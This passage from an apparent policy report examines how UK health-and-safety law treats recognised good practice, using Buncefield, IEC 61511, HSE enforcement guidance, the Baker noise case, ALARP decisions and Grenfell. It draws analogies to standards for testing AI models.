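The work took this long even though the regulators already had legal powers over the depots, the industry was small enough to reach through a few associations, and everyone had just seen what could go wrong. The task group focused on about 50 sites that resembled Buncefield. Later steps included a technical workshop in July 2008, which the Energy Institute's *Technical workshop proceedings* describe as an attempt to reach a common understanding of the overfill recommendations. The Process Safety Leadership Group was still consulting on its text in September 2009, less than three months before publication.

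#### How the regulators used it

The regulators began checking whether depots were complying before the final version was ready. The UK Government reported in November 2008 that about 90% of operators had made the eight priority improvements in the task group's first recommendations by the deadline of early 2007, and that the regulators took enforcement action where progress was unsatisfactory. Operators achieved 75% compliance with the next 16 recommendations by their deadline in mid-2008. By then the regulators had agreed with industry on SIL 1 as the minimum for existing sites. The Government considered this significantly more reliable than what had been usual in Britain, elsewhere in Europe or in the United States before Buncefield. Just over 80% of sites had reached the standard or had a plan to do so.

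After the 2009 report, operators had six months to compare their petrol tanks with the guidance and nine months to agree an improvement plan with the regulators. CDOIF later reported that the regulators had accepted the vast majority of the risk assessments for these tanks, and that many sites had already installed the new systems. CDOIF used this experience to write a simpler method for assessing tanks of other liquids, such as benzene and acetone.

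The groups became more cautious about the legal effect of their guidance. In 2007, the Buncefield Standards Task Group said that following its recommendations "will meet minimum legal standards" under COMAH. In 2009, the Process Safety Leadership Group said that a firm following its guidance would "normally be doing enough to comply with the law". CDOIF said only that inspectors "may refer" to its guideline when judging compliance. None of these documents is an ACOP. The 2009 report is hard to place in ONR's ranking, because HSE published it but an industry executive chaired the group that wrote it. HSE's publication of it probably gives it more weight than a trade association's guide.

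People outside HSE did not always use its terms. Ramsden (2010) wrote in *Buncefield Process Safety Report* that the recommendations had effectively become "best practice" for the industry. In HSE's terms they were good practice, because the leadership group had written minimum standards.

Recognition did not guarantee that everyone would follow the guidance. A review ten years after the explosion found significant progress but still aimed to turn "good practice" into "common practice", including in other industries and countries, according to IChemE's *Progress on process safety since Buncefield*. Ken Rivers, who had chaired the original task group, was by then leading the forum responsible for the review. In *Buncefield 20 years on*, HSE still credits the 2009 report with setting new benchmarks for overfill prevention and automatic shutdown. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield 20 years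 since the incident that changed how we regulate* (2025) says the agency has continued working to keep the lessons part of good industry practice.

### A technical standard: IEC 61511

The Buncefield groups took the idea of a safety integrity level from IEC 61511, an international standard published in Britain as BS EN 61511. The standard covers safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Such a system has a sensor to detect danger, a controller to select the response and a device, such as a valve, to carry it out. The standard applies throughout the system's life, from the first risk assessment through design and testing to later modifications.

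After Buncefield, the investigation board recommended the standard for overfill protection, and the regulators agreed and required new fuel storage sites to comply immediately. The standard provides a framework for working out how reliable a system must be, but it does not specify a level for particular applications (IEC, 2016, Part 3, scope). The fuel-storage groups therefore had to add the minimum of SIL 1 themselves. A guideline for testing AI models could have the same gap. It might describe a sound method without specifying how much testing is enough, and a regulator or industry group would then have to set a minimum.

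The standard is also an example of recognised good practice that includes an assessment method, but the method accompanies requirements for the equipment itself. The standard is therefore only limited evidence that HSE would recognise a guideline purely about measurement.

HSE recognises IEC 61511 in the guidance it gives its own specialists. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, which covers control and instrumentation, tells assessors to look for the standard to which a site designed its safety systems. If the operator did not use a currently recognised standard, such as IEC 61511 or the related BS EN 61508, it should justify its choice. If the systems are older than these standards, the operator should compare them with IEC 61511 to find any shortcomings. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* expressly calls both BS EN 61511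 and a separate standard for alarm systems relevant good practice.

Industry bodies have written guides to help firms apply the standard. For example, EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment, published *Application of IEC 61511 to safety instrumented systems in the process industries* in 2025. A firm may then work from an industry guide to an international standard. HSE accepts the standard as a way of meeting a duty in British law, but this recognition does not automatically extend to every guide about it.

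HSE applied the standard to another petrol overfill in *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a safety notice about equipment that captures petrol vapour at fuel terminals. HSE's investigators found that a unit's overfill protection depended on the control system that ran the unit, so when that system failed, the protection failed too and petrol escaped. HSE told operators to check their own units and modify them if necessary. It quoted three clauses of BS EN 61511 on keeping safety systems independent, and said that the standard "provides relevant good practice". It also quoted the Energy Institute's guidelines for these units, but described them only as "specific guidance".

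## What weight does good practice carry with inspectors and in court?

When an employer's precautions fall short of a recognised standard, an inspector has to decide how firmly to act. If the case reaches court, the court has to decide how much the shortfall proves. An employer that followed the standard can also end up in court, because people are sometimes harmed at sites that fully comply with it.

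### How inspectors use it

Inspectors from HSE and local authorities use HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* (version 3.2, 2013) to help decide how to respond to a breach. It sets out a seven-step method for making consistent decisions. HSE's web page *The Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* describes it as a guide, not a strict set of rules.

An inspector deals first with any risk of serious injury, if necessary by issuing a prohibition notice, which stops the work. For each remaining problem, the inspector judges the actual risk by how bad the harm could credibly be and how likely it is. This judgement is based on what could happen rather than what has happened, and HSE does not normally expect detailed calculations. The inspector then works out the benchmark risk, the risk that would remain if the duty-holder met the relevant standard. The difference between the two is the risk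 gap, which the inspector uses a table to grade as extreme, substantial, moderate or nominal.

Good practice protects a duty-holder during an inspection because, if the actual risk is no higher than the benchmark, there is no gap and the duty-holder is complying with the law.

If there is a gap, the response also depends on the authority of the standard. HSE has three classes:

- **Defined** standards are minimum requirements in Acts, regulations, orders and ACOPs.
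- **Established** standards include codes and European standards linked to legislation. They also include published or well-known standards that HSE, industry or others regard as the performance needed to meet a general duty.
- **Interpretative** standards are those that HSE or its specialists have put forward but not generally published, and those that an inspector works out from first principles.

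By these definitions, IEC 61511 and the 2009 fuel-storage report are probably established standards. The table shows the response HSE expects, before the inspector considers the duty-holder's record. An improvement notice requires the duty-holder to fix a breach by a deadline.

| Risk gap | Defined | Established | Interpretative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice, consider prosecution | Improvement notice, consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
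| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| Nominal | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

One of HSE's examples is a lathe with an unguarded metal bar spinning in it. The bar could catch someone's clothing and kill them, and HSE rates serious injury as probable. Regulations require employers to prevent access to such a bar, so the benchmark is no likelihood of serious injury. The gap is therefore extreme and the standard is defined, so HSE expects an improvement notice and the inspector should consider prosecution. The response would be the same if only an established industry code required the guard. If the inspector had to work out the need for a guard from first principles, the table would no longer point to prosecution.

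Defined and established standards lead to different responses only when the gap is moderate, so a well-known industry guide can carry nearly as much weight with inspectors as a regulation. The guide may also determine what the duty-holder has to do in practice. For example, if the law requires only "suitable and sufficient" lighting and sector guidance gives a brightness figure, HSE tells inspectors to use the figure.

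The inspector then looks at the duty-holder's record, including earlier accidents, previous enforcement and any deliberate attempt to save money by breaking the law. These factors usually leave the response unchanged or move it up or down one level, for example from a letter to an improvement notice. Finally, the inspector considers wider matters such as the public interest.

HSE treats a duty to assess risks differently, because an assessment does not usually control a risk directly. The inspector judges whether the assessment is absent, inadequate or has only minor faults, instead of looking for a risk gap. HSE expects the inspector to send a letter if the assessment is inadequate by an established standard, and to issue an improvement notice if there is no assessment. Prosecution is not usually appropriate. If a regulator took a similar approach to AI, a guideline on capability elicitation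 would probably fall under the duty to assess risks, since testing a model is part of assessing its risks. A developer that tested its model poorly could then expect a milder response than one that left out a recognised safeguard.

### What a criminal court does with it

HSE's classes of standard do not bind a court, and ONR accepts that relevant good practice has no legal basis of its own. The burden of proof is what matters in a prosecution. HSE's *Proving the offence*, part of its guide to enforcement, explains two sections of the 1974 Act that shift some of that burden to the defendant.

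Where the law requires something "so far as is practicable" or "so far as is reasonably practicable", section 40 requires the defendant to prove that it was not practicable, or not reasonably practicable, to do more than it did. In R v Davies (2002), the Court of Appeal confirmed that this is a full legal burden, so the defendant cannot just raise a doubt and leave the prosecution to answer it. The defendant need only show that its account is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than the prosecution's proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence on a further safety measure is evenly balanced, the defendant loses that point.

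Under section 17, if the prosecution proves that the defendant did not follow a relevant provision of an ACOP, the court treats this as proof that the defendant broke the legal requirement in question, unless the defendant shows that it met the requirement in another way.

Suppose an ACOP calls for monthly tests of a relief valve and a firm tests its valve once a year. Once the prosecution has proved this, the firm must show that it complied with the law in some other way, perhaps through continuous electronic monitoring. If the monthly test appears only in a trade association's guide, the prosecution can still use the guide as evidence, but the court decides how much it proves. The difference is smaller for SFAIRP duties, because in either case section 40 would require the firm to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The ACOP still helps the prosecution, because it establishes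 in advance what the firm has to answer.

Section 17 has no matching rule for a defendant that followed the code. That defendant can use the code as evidence that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The evidence will often be strong, but the court must still decide on the facts.

Ordinary guidance can also help the prosecution. Although section 40 puts the burden of proof on the defendant, HSE advises prosecutors to show what the defendant could reasonably have done, because prosecutors may lose the chance to do so after presenting their case. If the defendant claims that nobody could have foreseen the danger, prosecutors can respond with expert witnesses, HSE or industry guidance, and evidence of wider custom. An industry that publishes a guide therefore makes it harder for its members to plead ignorance. In sentencing, the court may also consider how far the defendant fell below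 the appropriate standard.

### General practice in negligence claims

Civil courts have dealt more directly with employers who followed common practice in their industry. In a negligence claim, an injured worker seeking compensation has to prove that the employer failed to take reasonable care. Negligence has no equivalent of section 40, and the employer does not need to show gross disproportion.

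In the UK Supreme Court's *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), the justices started from two earlier judgments. The first, by Mr Justice Swanwick in Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold (1968), set the test as what a reasonable and prudent employer would do, giving positive thought to its workers' safety. An employer may follow a "recognised and general practice" that others have followed for a substantial period in similar circumstances without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is "clearly bad". The employer must also keep reasonably up to date, and one that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than the standard precautions.

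Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (1984) concerned shipyards where employers usually did nothing about noise and workers went deaf. Mr Justice Mustill held that industry practice influences the standard of care but does not decide it, and that an employer cannot excuse itself by showing that others were just as negligent. But he also said courts should be slow to blame an employer for "not ploughing a lone furrow". He held the employers liable from 1963 because effective ear protection was available by then, and the Ministry of Labour's booklet *Noise and the Worker*, published that year, left them no excuse for ignorance. Official guidance helped the workers in this case, although it helped the employers in Baker.

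### Baker v Quantum Clothing

Mrs Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, aged 15. For the next 18 years, her noise exposure, averaged over an eight-hour day, was probably about 85 dB(A) (decibels adjusted for the sensitivity of the human ear). She suffered slight hearing loss. Hers was the only one of seven test cases, brought against four employers, in which the worker proved that noise at work had damaged her hearing.

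The Department of Employment had published a code of practice on noise in 1972, before the 1974 Act introduced ACOPs. The code set a limit of 90 dB(A) for eight hours of steady noise. Noise at that level has about three times the sound energy of noise at 85 dB(A). The Department called the limit a maximum acceptable level, not a desirable one, and warned that keeping to it would not guarantee safety for everyone, because some people's hearing is more easily damaged. The court had to decide whether an employer who stayed within the limit but offered no ear protection was taking reasonable care.

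#### Why the majority accepted the code

The trial judge rejected Mrs Baker's claim, but the Court of Appeal allowed it. The UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two. Lord Mance and Lord Dyson gave the main judgments for the majority, and Lord Saville agreed with them.

They accepted the trial judge's finding that the code was "official and clear". An expert committee had prepared it using the latest research then available. Engineers who had advised industry at the time testified that they had used the 90 dB(A) limit, and that HSE and its inspectors had done the same. In 1975 a factory inspector measured 89 dB(A) at Pretty Polly, one of the employers in the case, and recommended no action.

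Mrs Baker's lawyers pointed to a British Standard of 1976, which employers could have used to estimate how many workers would lose hearing at lower noise levels. Lord Mance replied that its tables offered no obvious place to set a limit. For 60-year-olds with 40 years of exposure, the tables gave the added risk of a specified level of hearing loss as 6% at 86 dB(A), 5% at 85 and 4% at 84. Like IEC 61511, the British Standard left others to decide how much risk was acceptable, and it referred readers to the 1972 code for a limit.

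The majority thought an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. By then, a 1987 government consultation document had made it generally known that a European directive would require employers to make ear protection available above 85 dB(A). The trial judge allowed employers about two more years to act, until 1 January 1990, when new noise regulations came into force.

An employer did not need to have consciously relied on the code. The trial judge treated Guy Warwick, the smallest of the four companies, like any other ordinary employer, although there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the code.

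#### Employers that knew more

By early 1983, however, managers at Pretty Polly and at Courtaulds, the parent group of another employer, understood that noise below the limit could damage some workers' hearing and that they ought to act. The trial judge held that both companies should have had protection in place by the beginning of 1985, but neither had to pay the workers in these test cases, who had not proved that their jobs had damaged their hearing.

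Lord Mance disagreed. He said these companies had only reached a stricter view than others of what to do about a known risk, having discovered nothing new, and the law should not penalise them for it. Lord Dyson thought a company could not go on relying on the limit once it had concluded that the limit was no longer acceptable. The trial judge's decision stood because Lord Mance's view did not have a majority.

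This is the clearest evidence in the case that following a code is not a legal safe harbour. A safe harbour would protect everyone who kept to the limit, whatever else they knew. Judging each employer by what it understood also creates an awkward incentive, since an employer that studies a risk closely can lose its protection sooner than one that does not. The trial judge admitted that this was unattractive but thought it inevitable under such a test. The same problem could arise in AI, where the developers that test their models most thoroughly are the most likely to learn that a published guideline misses something.

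#### Why the minority disagreed

Lord Kerr thought the code should have put employers on alert. It contained a clear warning that some workers might lose hearing at noise levels below the limit. It gave no estimate of how many or how badly, but from 1976 employers could find out. The engineers had advised their clients on how to comply with the code, but Lord Kerr thought the proper question was how to avoid foreseeable harm. The code's foreword called it "a blueprint for action", and he said it was certainly not one for inaction. Lord Clarke agreed.

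The evidence on cost supports them. The trial judge found no evidence that cost or difficulty justified not offering ear protection below 90 dB(A). A 1982 internal memorandum at Pretty Polly put the risk of hearing damage, a term it did not define, at 10% after 40 years at 85 dB(A). Fairly cheap equipment could have reduced that damage. A fresh weighing of risk against sacrifice would probably have favoured providing it well before 1990.

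Lord Saville thought that the minority relied too much on hindsight, which Lord Kerr denied. But the judges disagreed mainly about whether an official judgement that a risk was acceptable could excuse an employer from making its own, rather than about the science, which had hardly changed since 1970. The table shows how much the answer changed the date from which employers would be liable for noise between 85 and 90 dB(A).

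| Decision | Ordinary employers | Courtaulds and Pretty Polly |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge, restored by the Supreme Court | January 1990 | Beginning of 1985 |
| Court of Appeal, in negligence | January 1988 | Late 1983 |
| Court of Appeal, under the Factories Act | January 1978 | January 1978 |
| Lord Kerr, dissenting | Late 1970s | Late 1970s |

The Court of Appeal had awarded Mrs Baker two-thirds of £5,000, for 12 of her 18 years of exposure, but the Supreme Court's decision left her with no award.

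### The statutory claim

Mrs Baker had also sued under section 29(1) of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make and keep every workplace safe, so far as was reasonably practicable. This claim is closer to the ALARP test. Here too, the employer had to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, but the worker first had to show that the workplace was unsafe.

The Court of Appeal had held that what is safe does not change with time, and that an official body's view of acceptable risk was irrelevant to what was reasonably practicable. The majority in the UK Supreme Court held that safety depends on the general knowledge and standards of the time. Mrs Baker's workplace was safe by the standard of the 1972 code, so her claim failed and the court did not have to decide whether ear protection was reasonably practicable.

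Lord Mance and Lord Dyson commented on that question, but their remarks were not needed for the decision and so do not bind later courts. Lord Mance thought it strange to exclude general practice from the weighing, though he called it "no more than a factor", whose weight depends on the circumstances. Lord Dyson went further, saying that if an official body has described a level of risk as acceptable, this is likely to be "cogent evidence" that the risk is minimal and that an employer can reasonably disregard it.

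Lord Mance also objected to the Court of Appeal's view that an employer must show at least a "substantial disproportion" between cost and risk, because those words are not in the statute. Lord Kerr, in dissent, supported the requirement of gross disproportion from Edwards. HSE still explains reasonable practicability to its prosecutors in terms of gross disproportion.

### How far the decision reaches

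Baker was a compensation claim under the common law and an older Act, so it does not settle how a criminal court should treat good practice under the 1974 Act. Lord Mance thought it would be strange if the older, narrower duty were stricter than the one in the 1974 Act. He cited R v Chargot (2008), in which the House of Lords said that the 1974 Act is concerned with material risks that a reasonable person would recognise and guard against. Lord Clarke replied that the two Acts use different words. A defendant charged under the 1974 Act could cite the majority's reasoning, but would still bear the burden of proof under section 40.

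Lawyers on both sides soon saw that the case might matter outside the knitting industry. Cetnik and Keen, whose firm had acted for one of the employers, suggested in *Noise-induced hearing loss at Supreme Court* that it could affect claims under similarly worded legislation. O'Leary (2011), who had been one of Mrs Baker's barristers, noted in *Loud & clear?* that the decision had overruled a long-standing Court of Appeal authority and could have a marked effect on injury claims. *Factory fit*, in Solicitors Journal, reported that employers and insurers had welcomed the decision as a victory for common sense, but the article also called it unsatisfactory in some crucial areas, and not only for claimants.

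Even the majority did not treat codes as conclusive. Lord Dyson said that following a relevant code "will often afford a defence" to a negligence claim, but that no rule of law makes a code the standard of care. A code might not protect an employer, for example, if heavy lobbying had weakened it, if everyone in the field had become resigned to the danger, or if it had fallen behind science and technology.

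The 1972 code survived these objections largely because a government department had issued it on expert advice, employers and unions were both represented on the committee that recommended it, and inspectors had enforced it for years. A guideline that AI developers wrote for themselves would have none of this support at first. A court could still consider it as evidence of what careful developers do, but would have more reason to ask whether they had set the standard to suit themselves.

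## When is following good practice not enough?

A duty-holder can follow a sound, recognised code and still need to do more. HSE's 2003 guidance for inspectors gives the example of a site that may need extra measures because one event could harm many people and the circumstances are not fully within the code's scope. HSE's staff guide also lists complex situations and new technologies for which no relevant good practice exists. ONR calls relevant good practice "usually only a starting point" in novel or unusual circumstances, or where the underlying risk is high.

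The reason that following good practice is not enough differs by situation. With a new technology, nobody has yet weighed the risk against the sacrifice. If a site is outside the code's scope, somebody has weighed them, but only for other sites. A complex site may have a good code for every piece of equipment but none for how a fire in one unit would affect the next. Where many people could die at once, even a relevant code may not be enough, because a small mistake in it could be disastrous.

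A duty-holder with no specific code to follow can start from good practice in comparable circumstances. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the regulator, HSE, says it would look at such practice and ask whether it could be transferred or adapted. HSE did something similar in 1993 at Pinner Fair, which brings about 50,000 people a year into the narrow centre of a London suburb. Its staff watched workers set up, run and dismantle the fair, then compared what they saw with codes of practice and similar events. They found that simple changes to layout and organisation would remove some hazards, such as workers taking down rides while crowds were still there, and greatly reduce others. They ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high" without calculating probabilities. A year later, HSE found significant improvements.

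### HSE's five steps

For cases that good practice does not settle, HSE set out five steps for the duty-holder:

1. Review the possible accidents and the arrangements for preventing, controlling and mitigating them.
2. Identify the relevant good practice.
3. Comply with it as far as it applies.
4. Ask whether any other measures would be effective in reducing the risks further.
5. Work out which of these are reasonably practicable, and implement them.

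Suppose a firm stores large lithium batteries near some houses, and the only recognised guidance it can find is for ordinary warehouses. At step 1, it realises that one burning battery could ignite the others and send toxic smoke towards the houses. It then installs the alarms and fire doors the guidance calls for. At step 4, it lists three further measures: storing the batteries at low charge, leaving wider gaps between them, and moving to a remote site.

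The last step is the first-principles assessment, which compares risk and sacrifice directly under the Edwards test. Keeping the charge low costs the firm almost nothing, so it should do that without any calculation. Moving might cost millions, and it might achieve little if the other measures already keep a fire small. The wider gaps are harder to judge because they would take up a third of the storage space, so a cost-benefit analysis may help. HSE warns its staff against a "belt and braces" approach, in which they keep asking for one more barrier regardless of cost.

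The order in which a firm considers its options can change the result. Suppose a hazard is expected to cause £100,000 of harm over the life of a plant. A simple measure costs £10,000 and removes 80% of the harm, while a better one costs £150,000 and removes 95%. Considered alone, the better measure costs about 1.6 times its £95,000 benefit, so it is required if the threshold for gross disproportion is 3. But if the firm installs the simple measure first, only £20,000 of harm is left. The better measure would then prevent another £15,000 of harm, a tenth of its cost, and the firm could reject it. In its circular on major hazards, HSE therefore told inspectors to compare every option with the same starting point. ONR looks for an analysis that begins with the safest option.

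Step 4 also depends on how hard people look for further measures. Under the same circular, if neither the inspectors nor the operator could think of another reasonable measure, the risks counted as ALARP. A poor search could therefore make a site look better than it was. HSE partly guarded against this by commissioning a database of risk-reduction measures for its assessors to consult.

The five steps come from guidance that HSE now treats as historical and is reviewing. ONR's current guide keeps the same reasoning and reduces the gross disproportion test to two questions: what more could the duty-holder do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do so?

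### How the level of risk changes the answer

Under HSE's withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, operators had to have relevant good practice in place. What else they had to show, and in how much depth, depended on where the remaining risk fell in the tolerability framework. The table shows these former requirements, using HSE's 2001 figures for a worker's annual risk of death. For members of the public, the upper limit was 1 in 10,000 a year.

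| Region | Worker's annual risk | What HSE asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator could rely on codes, standards and good practice, if they were relevant and up to date |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the two limits | A demonstration specific to the site, in more depth as the risk rose |
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Action to reduce the risk, almost irrespective of cost |

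The risk at the top of the middle region is a thousand times the risk at the bottom. Near the bottom, an operator could explain in words what more it might do and why it had not done it. Near the top, HSE expected a full quantitative risk assessment and a more thorough search for further measures, and rejecting a measure on cost became harder. In its circular on major hazards, HSE put the threshold for gross disproportion between cost and benefit at a factor of 1 or 2 for risks that were almost broadly acceptable, and at 10 or more at the edge of the intolerable region.

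To find out whether codes were enough, an operator first had to estimate the risk, which is part of the work that good practice is supposed to save. HSE gave its assessors quick methods for this, including one based on the largest number of people an accident could kill and how often that accident might happen. A rough estimate is good enough if the risk is far from a boundary. If a worker's estimated risk is 1 in 50 million, the estimate could be ten times too low and the true risk would still be broadly acceptable. If the estimate is 1 in 2 million, the same error would mean that the true risk was too high to be broadly acceptable.

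HSE took two views of the lowest region. In the withdrawn guidance, it assumed that further measures there were not reasonably practicable, although operators should at least consider obvious and cheap ones. In its 2003 guidance, it said only that it might choose not to pursue a small improvement, and that the legal duty remained. ONR takes the second view today, which fits the law better because neither the 1974 Act nor the Edwards judgment exempts small risks from the weighing. A duty-holder with a broadly acceptable risk can expect less attention from inspectors but may still have to install a cheap and effective safeguard that the code omits.

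### The offshore industry's framework

*Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the offshore industry's trade association, Oil & Gas UK, classifies decisions into three types by how new, uncertain and contentious they are, as well as by the size of the risk. The types are points on a continuum.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Normal business that people understand well | New to the company or area, or infrequent | New and unproven, or a first use |
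| Good practice | Well defined | Poorly defined, or several options meet it | None for the activity as a whole |
| Uncertainty | Minimal | Some, but established methods can assess it | Significant, with unproven data or methods, or experts who disagree |
| Outside interest | Little | Some partners or other people may object | Pressure groups or national media likely to be critical |
| Usual basis for the decision | Good practice | Good practice and engineering risk assessment | Both of these and a precautionary approach |

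A company has to meet any applicable good practice, or do at least as well, in all three types. Engineering risk assessment adds calculations about the particular installation, such as how far a flame would reach. A precautionary approach replaces uncertain figures with cautious assumptions, which makes the company more likely to install a safety measure. The company may even have to adopt a measure whose cost appears grossly disproportionate. This can be reconciled with Edwards, because the company has to prove gross disproportion and cannot do so with such uncertain figures.

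Oil & Gas UK follows HSE's policy, which calls for precaution only when there is good reason, from evidence or a plausible account of the cause, to believe that serious harm might occur. A company should consider the worst case that could really happen, but not hypothetical hazards that have no evidence.

The association defines good practice as what competent organisations do to manage hazards they understand well. It chose this wording over HSE's so that the industry could reach a consensus without the regulator. A company might therefore class a decision as type A because its competitors all do the same, even though HSE has never judged whether the practice is enough.

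One of the association's type B examples is a new pipeline from an undersea well to a platform 8 kilometres away. The company had to decide whether to fit a seabed isolation valve, which could cut off the flow if the pipeline broke near the platform. Good practice did not settle the matter, because some similar North Sea pipelines had these valves and others did not. Without a valve, the extra risk to an individual worker was 4 in 100,000 a year, on top of an existing 3 in 10,000, so the total was in the tolerable region. Risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis showed that fitting the valve was reasonably practicable.

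#### A type C example: the corroded caisson

The type C example concerns a gas platform that had been operating for about 20 years. A caisson, here a heavy vertical drainage pipe, hung directly above the pipeline that carried gas away. The caisson was corroding, and its clamps could fail. The operator had no inspection data for the parts that worried it most. If the caisson fell and broke the pipeline, gas would engulf the platform. A seabed valve was supposed to limit the leak, but nobody could test whether it would close. The platform normally had 76 people on board, and the operator was planning maintenance that would raise the number to 300.

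The operator used a low and a high estimate for each uncertain figure. For the case in which the valve failed, they were:

| | Low | High | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the caisson falls in a year | 0.0083 | 0.056 | Two of 12 caissons had failed, either over 20 years of steady risk or within the last 3 years because of ageing |
| Chance that it hits the pipeline | 0.17 | 1 | The low figure came from a model of objects dropped from above the water, but the caisson already pointed at the pipeline |
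| Chance that the gas ignites | 0.1 | 1 | Published industry data, or near certainty because of the platform's flare and the length of the leak |

Multiplying the low figures gives 0.0083 × 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.00014, or about one fire in 7,000 years. The high figures give 0.056, or one in 18 years, about 400 times as often. The operator assumed that such a fire would kill everyone on board. On that assumption, the caisson would give a worker who spent 40% of the year offshore an annual risk of death between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 45. The geometric mean, the type of midpoint the operator used, is about 1 in 900, slightly over the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers.

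With a range this wide, a cost-benefit analysis could have supported almost any decision. The operator concluded that the risk to individuals was very probably intolerable and shut down the platform. To restart, it planned to inspect the caisson as far as possible, restrain it from falling, and remove it as soon as practicable. It assumed that the inspection and the restraint each had an independent 10% chance of failing, so together they would reduce the risk a hundredfold. Even the high estimate would then fall to about 1 in 4,500, or roughly 1 in 1,900 once the platform's other risks are included. That is within the limit, but the result depends on the safeguards being independent, and hidden corrosion where the restraint gripped the caisson could defeat both.

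Before restarting, the operator also had to investigate the seabed valve. It would assume that the valve didn't work unless it could be confident that the valve had closed. This fits a rule in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, where HSE refuses to treat "absence of evidence of risk" as "evidence of absence of risk". HSE does accept that repeatedly finding nothing may count as evidence, provided the search was appropriate and thorough. The same reasoning applies when testers find no dangerous ability in an AI model.

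### Guidance and fire tests at Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the outside with insulation and panels made of thin aluminium sheets around a polyethylene core. In its first report, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that these panels were the main reason the flames spread so quickly, and that the outer walls did not meet the legal requirement to resist the spread of fire adequately.

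That requirement is in the Building Regulations, which are separate from the 1974 Act and do not use the ALARP test. But the two regimes have a similar structure. The regulations set a broad goal, and the government publishes guidance on how to meet it, which for fire safety is Approved Document B. Under the Building Act 1984, a builder accused of breaking the regulations can cite compliance with the guidance as evidence in its defence, but not as conclusive proof.

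#### How the guidance replaced the requirement

In its final report (September 2024), the Inquiry found that many in the construction industry had treated Approved Document B as a definitive statement of what the law required. This was understandable, because it is much easier for a designer to check a product against a specified rating than to decide whether a whole wall resists fire "adequately".

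The guidance accepted a rating called Class 0 for the outer surface of tall buildings. Laboratories awarded it after small-scale tests, which mainly showed how a material's surface behaved in flame and heat. A panel with a metal face could do well in these tests even if its plastic core would burn fiercely once the fire reached it. A designer could therefore conclude that a product with the right rating complied, without considering how the finished wall would burn.

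#### How manufacturers misused the tests

The Inquiry also found that manufacturers used "deliberate and sustained strategies to manipulate the testing processes", as the BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* reported. It described three main cases.

Arconic made the cladding panels. Installers could rivet them flat or, as at Grenfell, fold them into box shapes called cassettes. Arconic commissioned tests in which the cassettes performed very badly, but concealed the results from the private company that certified the product. According to the Inquiry, Arconic hid the true danger from the market from 2005 until after the fire. Arconic has denied misleading anyone or selling an unsafe product.

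Celotex made most of the insulation. In 2014, it put the product through a large-scale test of a complete wall, to which it had added fire-resistant boards in critical places to make sure the wall passed. It then marketed the insulation as acceptable for tall buildings without mentioning the boards. The Inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, was complicit.

Kingspan, whose insulation made up a small part of the walls, relied on a large-scale test from 2005. Such a test applies only to the exact combination of materials in the tested wall, but Kingspan claimed for years that the result showed its insulation was suitable for tall buildings in general. It had also changed the product since the test, and later tests of walls containing the new version went disastrously.

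Each of these cases shows a different weakness in the evidence behind a benchmark. Arconic withheld bad results, Celotex tested something different from what it sold, and Kingspan used a real result to support claims about walls that nobody had tested. An inspector who checked only that a product had the right certificate would have missed all three. The Inquiry observed that fire safety depends partly on appropriate test methods and partly on reliable information about the results. Good guidance on how to run a test helps only with the test methods.

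AI developers could misuse tests in similar ways. A developer might publish only its reassuring results, test a different version of the model from the one it releases, or apply a result from one scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) to every other way of using the model. Like the manufacturers, it could profit from a result that makes its product look safe.

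#### Was the benchmark to blame?

The fault arguably lay in bad guidance and weak enforcement rather than in the use of benchmarks as such, and much of the Inquiry's evidence supports this. In 2001, a large-scale test for the government showed that panels with the same kind of core burned violently, but officials kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules. In 2013, after an earlier fatal fire in a London tower block, a coroner recommended that the government review the guidance, but it did not treat the matter as urgent. The local council's building control department also failed to check the refurbishment properly. By HSE's criteria, a rating based on small surface tests would have been a doubtful basis for good practice on tall buildings, because HSE asks how well a measure controls the risk.

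A better benchmark would probably have kept the panels off the tower. In 2018, the government replaced the existing rule with a simpler and stricter one, a ban on combustible materials in the outer walls of most new tall residential buildings in England. Case-by-case assessment would not necessarily have been safer, since the specialist fire engineers on the refurbishment never completed their fire safety strategy for the building.

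The reply is right that Grenfell does not discredit benchmarks in general, but that is less helpful to people who have to rely on one. Designers who trusted the guidance could not see the confidential 2001 test or the results that Arconic had concealed, and the same kind of cladding went up on hundreds of other buildings. The Inquiry recommended revising Approved Document B and putting a warning in each section that following the guidance will not necessarily satisfy the Building Regulations.

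## What happens to the benchmark as knowledge and technology change?

Good practice can go out of date because it records a judgement made with the knowledge, equipment and prices of its time. For example, a fire test in 2001 gave officials good reason to tighten the guidance on cladding, but they had still not done so when Grenfell Tower burned in 2017.

In its 2003 guidance for inspectors, HSE gives several reasons why good practice may change. New technology may control a hazard better, perhaps by removing it. A control may become cheaper, or firms may find better ways of managing the work. People may also learn more about the hazard, or stop accepting the level of risk that the existing practice leaves. ONR adds new legislation and calls for regular reviews of relevant good practice (RGP).

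A cheaper control or new knowledge changes the figures in the Edwards test. A change in what people will tolerate is harder to deal with because it alters neither the cost of a measure nor the harm it prevents, so experts cannot settle it by measurement.

### New and existing plant

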